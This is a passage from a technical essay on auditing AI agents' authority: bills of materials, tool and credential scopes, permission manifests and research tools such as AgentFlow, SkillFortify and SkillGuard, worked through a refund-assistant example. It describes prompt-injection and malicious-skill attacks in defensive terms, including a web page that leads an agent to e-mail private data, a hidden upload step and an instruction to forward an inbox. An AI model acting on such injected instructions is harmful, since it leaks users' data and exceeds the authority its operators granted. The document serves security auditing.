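| 5. Read the real scope of each credential | Access settings at the service that accepts it | How the model will use that access |
| 6. Compare | The rows from step 2 and the findings from steps 3 to 5 | Whether to change the document or the system |
| 7. Give each mismatch an owner | The names of the people who can change the code, settings or account | Whether the owner's fix will work |
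| 8. Repeat on every change | Notice of changes to code, settings, prompts, tools, models and credentials | Changes that nobody reports |

### Recording the version and the declared authority

For a conventional program, a version number and a hash may be enough to identify what the reviewer examined, but an agent's behaviour also depends on text and settings that may not be in the package. Chu would extend the bill of materials to include the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), the initial contents of the agent's memory, and the MCP servers it connects to. The refund assistant's system prompt belongs in the record because it contains the £100 limit. If the company keeps the prompt outside the package, somebody could delete the limit without altering any of the 50 components.

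A single hash can cover all these files. Radanliev and colleagues' framework for data analysis jobs computes one from a job's SBOM, scripts, configuration and outputs, which an auditor can later check against a registry. If the values differ, something has changed, but the combined hash doesn't show what, so a separate hash for each file is also useful. For a hosted model or the payment service, the reviewer can record only the address, the date and whatever version the provider states.

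The next step is to put the documents in a form that a reviewer can compare with a credential. A description such as "uses a payment service" is too vague. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents much as an operating system controls programs, offers a better model. Its capability entries specify the tools an agent may call, the resources it may use, the range of inputs it may supply, when the entry is valid, and whether a person must approve. The reviewer can record the same information in five columns, with any time restriction under "limit".

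| Actor | Action | Target | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Make a refund | Payment service | £100 per refund; no total stated | None needed |
| Assistant | Make a larger refund | Payment service | Not stated | A person; role not stated |
| Assistant | Not stated | Order database | Not stated | Not stated |
| Assistant | Not stated | E-mail service | Not stated | Not stated |

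The documents don't state what access the assistant has to the order database or the e-mail service. "Read" for the database and "send" for the e-mail service are natural guesses, but entering them would hide a question the maker could answer in a minute, such as whether the assistant can also change orders.

### From components to tools and credentials

SBOM generators make enough mistakes that the reviewer has to check the list against the finished package. For the refund assistant, this means deleting four entries and adding ten, which brings the total from 44 to 50. In a real audit, the reviewer wouldn't know the correct total in advance, so they should also record how they searched.

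The corrected list still doesn't show which part of the system can issue a refund. Code analysis and run-time records can link components to network calls, but an audit also needs to link each agent to the tools it can use. Suppose a system has a search tool, an e-mail tool and two agents, one of which reads web pages. If that agent can also send e-mail, a malicious page might cause it to send private data to an attacker. The danger is lower if only the other agent can send e-mail, but a plain list of parts would be the same in both cases.

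AgentFlow, the program by Wang and colleagues that analyses agent code, records these links in a graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory and control policies such as approval steps. Three kinds of edge connect them:

- component edges, which show what a developer attached to each agent
- control edges, which show what an agent can call or hand its task to, and whether a policy stands in between
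- data edges, which show where information can flow

AgentFlow produces a bill of materials by following the component edges from each agent and listing every (agent, item) pair it finds. The team compared the results with those of three existing tools on 100 Python projects, 20 for each of five agent frameworks. AgentFlow analysed 98 projects, while the other tools ran on all 100.

| Tool | Total entries | Agents | Callable capabilities | Agent-to-capability links |
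|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera | 3,615 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 194 | 0 |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 565 | 403 |

Trusera's tool produced the longest lists, but mostly of models, software packages and similar items. Drako's found agents and tools but didn't record which agent could use which tool. Cisco's recorded 20 links between agents and models, but none between agents and tools. Any of the three could therefore help a reviewer with step 3, but would be of little use for step 4.

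These counts don't show that AgentFlow's lists are accurate, because they only record what each tool reported, and the paper gives no precision or recall for the bills of materials. Each link joins one agent to one capability, so the 403 links leave at least 162 of the 565 capabilities with no recorded agent, either because no agent uses them or because AgentFlow missed the link. The team did check AgentFlow's results on a related task, which was to find agents in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool. Two researchers confirmed 73 of 100 reports and found nine missed risks among 100 agents that AgentFlow hadn't reported. Some of the misses involved tools that the program attached while running.

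The list of pairs also leaves out control policies, so a reviewer would have to go back to the full graph to fill in the approval column.

AgentFlow might well link the refund assistant to its refund tool, but analyzing the assistant's code can't establish how large a refund the payment service will accept, because the company set that when it opened the account. The reviewer should check the credential's scope in the payment service's own settings, since a key with "limited" in its name may have no limit.

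If the settings are unclear, the reviewer can request an unapproved £101 refund in the service's test environment. If the request is accepted, the credential has no £100 limit there. A refusal is weaker evidence of a limit, because the request may have failed for another reason, such as the order being worth less than £101. The test and live accounts can also have different settings.

### Comparing and assigning

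Let D be the set of actions that the documents declare, and P the set of actions that the reviewer found to be possible. The comparison produces two lists:

- P \ D, the actions that are possible but undeclared
- D \ P, the actions that are declared but that the reviewer found no way for the system to take

The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". Each action includes its limit and approval, so a £900 refund that a manager approved is different from one that nobody approved. The unapproved refund belongs to P \ D because the credential permits it and the documents don't. An action in D \ P, which the documents allow but the credential doesn't, might belong to a feature that the maker removed, or the reviewer might have missed something.

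The comparison can reveal a mismatch but can't determine what to do about it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that compares a tool's description with its observed effects and records each difference as a fact, such as "undeclared network access". A separate set of rules then determines whether to reject the tool, restrict it, issue a warning or block the action at run time. This separation seems sensible for human reviewers too, because a hospital and a toy shop could agree that the refund assistant contacts an analytics company and still want different responses.

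Some rows will remain untested, and how a reviewer counts them affects the result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the advertised behaviour of tools in simulated test environments with their actual behaviour. For instance, one tool cancels a calendar event, but the tools that list events still return it. The paper reports a mismatch in at least 5 of 25 tools. Its checker couldn't score three others, so the total could be as high as 8. Reporting "5 of 22" would have hidden this gap in the testing. An audit should likewise include a row for each untested question, such as whether the translation provider passes text to a subcontractor.

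Each mismatch then needs an owner who can fix it. The refund assistant's maker can correct the SBOM and change the code, but it can't narrow a credential that belongs to its customer. The customer can narrow the credential but can't delete the crash-report uploader from the maker's code. A mismatch with no owner may stay open through several audits while each side waits for the other. The audit software can't be expected to stop a release by itself, either. Radanliev and colleagues, for example, leave automatic blocking in their framework to future work.

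### Tracking changes in authority

The results can be out of date soon after the audit, even if the software version hasn't changed. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) use the term "agentic authority drift" for a change in what a deployed agent can do or has permission to do, such as a new tool, a broader credential or the removal of an approval step. To track such changes, they propose a file, also called AgentRiskBOM, with ten groups of fields. It describes the agent's authority and refers to the agent's SBOM and AI BOM for everything else.

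| Group | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment |
| Model | Provider, version, hosting, link to an AI BOM |
| Prompt policy | Hashes of prompts, controls on changing them |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Data sources, classification, retention |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, network access, sandboxing |
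| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, approval steps, emergency stop |
| Links between agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust domains |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved data and approvals |
| Provenance | Generator, date, signature, links to other bills of materials |

The format also records the scope of credentials, so it has a place for both the approval rule on refunds and the unlimited payment credential, which the G7's elements don't clearly cover. Authors can mark a field as unknown or not applicable rather than guess, and can give a hash of a secret prompt instead of its text.

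Dutta and Moharir produced files for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and Aider. They made 33 random changes to these files, at most three per file, such as adding a tool, expanding a permission or turning off logging. A program that compares the old and new files detected all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

That check is useful before a release, but a perfect score is unsurprising because every change was to a field the program compares. The test doesn't show that the program would detect undeclared behaviour. If somebody gave the refund assistant a broader credential without editing the file, the old and new files would be identical and the program would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations and that their result doesn't extend to general vulnerability discovery.

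AgentRiskBOM's developers compared it with other bills of materials, but their scores need some caution. They scored each format in a matrix of 16 kinds of information, with one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an AI BOM 1.5 and an SBOM 1. But the developers chose the 16 rows themselves, and only AgentRiskBOM received any points on 13 of them. One is a "forensic readiness score", a feature of their own software. The matrix has a single row for software dependencies and none for licences or known vulnerabilities, which they leave to the SBOM. It also gives SBOMs no points for external actions, although a CycloneDX service entry arguably deserves half a point. The ratio of 14 to 1 therefore means very little, but the matrix is good evidence that ordinary SBOMs have no fields for approval steps.

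The same files produce a risk score, which is most useful for deciding which agents to review first. Two scoring formulas ranked the 13 agents fairly similarly (correlation 0.73) but gave the same label to only 46% of them.

The figures on logging may matter more to an auditor. Dutta and Moharir scored each agent out of 100 on how well someone could reconstruct an incident from its records. Coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. An auditor reviewing such an agent might have to set up their own logging before starting step 4.

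### A skill bill of materials and its guarantee

Finding undeclared behaviour requires comparing a component's declaration with the component itself. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that makes this comparison for agent skills and also produces a skill bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Each skill's entry lists its name, version, format, hash, declared capabilities, dependencies on other skills, trust score, and any known vulnerabilities or findings.

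SkillFortify defines a capability as a resource plus a level of access. It has eight resources, including files, the network and the shell, and four levels:

none < read < write < admin

The program infers the level a skill needs from its code and instructions. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command implies at least write access to the shell. A skill passes if, for every resource r:

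inferred level(r) ≤ declared level(r)

Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declared capabilities when it runs. The program checks that each skill's declared level is at least as high as its inferred level, so the guarantee depends on the inferred level never being lower than the access the skill really uses.

That condition holds only for behaviour that SkillFortify models, and Bhardwaj calls its catalogue of such behaviour "necessarily partial". A skill that assembles a web address or shell command while running may escape the analysis. Bhardwaj also gives a theorem about blocking forbidden actions at run time, but the theorem applies to a sandbox that doesn't exist yet. The threat model assumes that no skill can break out of a correctly built sandbox without a capability that allows it.

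The check also needs a declaration to work with, and most skills in the marketplace study described earlier had none.

On a benchmark of 540 skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the 270 benign ones. It missed all eight malicious skills that imitated the name of a company's private skill, because nothing in their contents reveals the imitation. Bhardwaj generated the benchmark with a program and warns that real benign skills would be a harder test, because they routinely use the network and run other programs. SkillFortify may therefore raise false alarms on skills in a real marketplace.

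Even a correct guarantee can be too coarse for an audit. The expense-claims skill, for example, instructs the agent to post each claim to a web address. If its author declares write access to the network, the skill passes no matter which server receives the claims, because capabilities in this scheme don't specify a destination.

### Turning a declaration into a limit

A declaration doesn't restrict a system unless a program enforces it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces declarations for agent skills through a permission manifest, a file that lists the capabilities a skill may use and specifies whether to allow each one, deny it or ask the user. SkillGuard intercepts every tool call, works out which capability the call needs, and looks for it in the manifest. If the call is a shell command, a small helper agent also reads the command and any scripts it runs to find out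 what other capabilities they need.

In one example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill that edits Word documents. The step runs a script that uploads the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest doesn't include uploads, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with three agents, which gave 150 runs for each type of attack. Attacks that blended in with a skill's instructions succeeded in 53 runs without SkillGuard and 31 with it. More obvious attacks succeeded in 55 runs without it and 27 with it. These reductions are substantial, but most of the blended attacks that worked without SkillGuard presumably still worked with it. The researchers approved every declared request automatically, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. They also used relatively small models, and the results could differ with larger ones.

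SkillGuard also reduced the number of legitimate tasks that agents completed from 108 to 100 out of 124, and the whole loss came from one agent, Codex CLI. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the tasks needed, even though two researchers had studied each skill before writing its manifest. This somewhat supports the earlier explanation of why Android developers request too much access.

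Some of the successful attacks needed only declared permissions. One skill had a general network permission because it sent e-mail. An attacker instructed the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which required the same permission. Pan and colleagues conclude that such a permission can't distinguish intended from unintended destinations, and recommend that manifests also specify domains or web addresses.

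Their recommendation would stop a skill from uploading data to an unfamiliar server. It probably wouldn't stop the attack in their own example, because the forwarded messages would presumably go through the same e-mail service as legitimate ones. That attack calls for a limit on recipients. The right kind of limit depends on which column of the declared-authority table it has to enforce:

- An outbound allow-list, such as the firewall's list of approved services, enforces the target column. If the firewall applies one list to the whole machine, though, the translation library could still send text to the analytics provider.
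- A narrow credential, such as one that works only for refunds of up to £100, enforces the action and limit columns.
- A permission manifest enforces the action column inside the agent, before a request reaches the network. It can also require a person's approval.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* adds that these checks should refuse anything ambiguous and be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same answer. The sentence in the refund assistant's system prompt meets neither condition.

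### What a signature proves

With limits in place, the maker may want to assure customers that nobody has altered the package since the audit. One way to do this is with a signed attestation, a statement about a file or process that somebody signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed. Dutta and Moharir note that the in-toto system uses such attestations to let users verify the steps in producing software, from the start of the project to deployment.

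As with a signed SBOM, a valid signature doesn't make the statement true. In Bhardwaj's threat model, an attacker can't forge another person's signature but can publish a skill that does more than it declares. If the attacker signs that skill with their own key, the signature will be valid and the declaration false. (SkillFortify doesn't implement signing yet, although its lock file has fields for attestations.)

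Chu proposes an attestation for hosted models, in which the provider signs a certificate that ties a model's name to one version of its API endpoint. Customers could check the certificate without access to the model's weights. This could expose the resellers described earlier, because a reseller couldn't produce the official provider's certificate for its own address. The certificate wouldn't show which model answered a given request, since the provider could still send some requests to a cheaper model behind the certified address.

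The reviewer can sign the audit results too. The signed statement should include the date, the hashes from step 1, the scope of each credential and any untested questions. If someone later replaces the payment credential, the signature will still be valid, so a customer has to compare the current scope with the one in the statement.

### The refund assistant's results

The audit of the refund assistant finds 18 mismatches: ten unlisted components, four wrong entries, three undeclared services and one credential broader than the stated limit. For each mismatch, the owner can remove, restrict or document the component, service or credential involved.

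| Finding | Decision | Owner | Check before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unlisted components | Document them in the SBOM | Maker | A new comparison with the package finds all 50 |
| Four wrong entries | Remove them from the SBOM | Maker | Every entry matches something in the package |
| Usage-analytics endpoint | Document it | Maker | The manual and the inventory name the provider and the data sent |
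| Translation service | Restrict it to approved providers, and document them | Company running the assistant, with the maker updating the documents | The firewall blocks any other provider |
| Crash-report service | Remove the uploader | Maker | Code analysis finds no path to the service |
| Payment credential | Restrict it to £100 per refund | Company running the assistant | The payment service refuses a valid £101 request without approval |

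Documenting the ten components is urgent even if they are harmless, because nobody using the old SBOM would have checked them for known vulnerabilities. If the reviewer later finds that the assistant doesn't use one of them, the maker can remove it from the next version.

Documenting the analytics endpoint is enough because a company that objects can block it without stopping refunds. This assumes the reports contain only usage data. If they also include customers' messages, the maker should restrict what it sends.

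The translation service needs a restriction as well as an entry, because the company can switch providers by editing a configuration file. The crash-report uploader is easier to deal with because the assistant doesn't seem to rely on it. Removing it should cause little disruption, and the firewall can block it until the next release.

The maker could also remove the last mismatch by changing the manual to say that the credential permits refunds of any amount. The documents would then be accurate, but a customer could still talk the assistant into a £900 refund. Restricting the credential is better because the company never meant to let the assistant issue refunds that large.

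The assistant's documents don't limit the number of refunds or who can receive its e-mails, so neither appears among the 18 mismatches. An audit against declared authority can't flag a power that the declaration leaves open. The reviewer should send the company the "not stated" cells as a separate list of questions, starting with how much the assistant may refund in a day.
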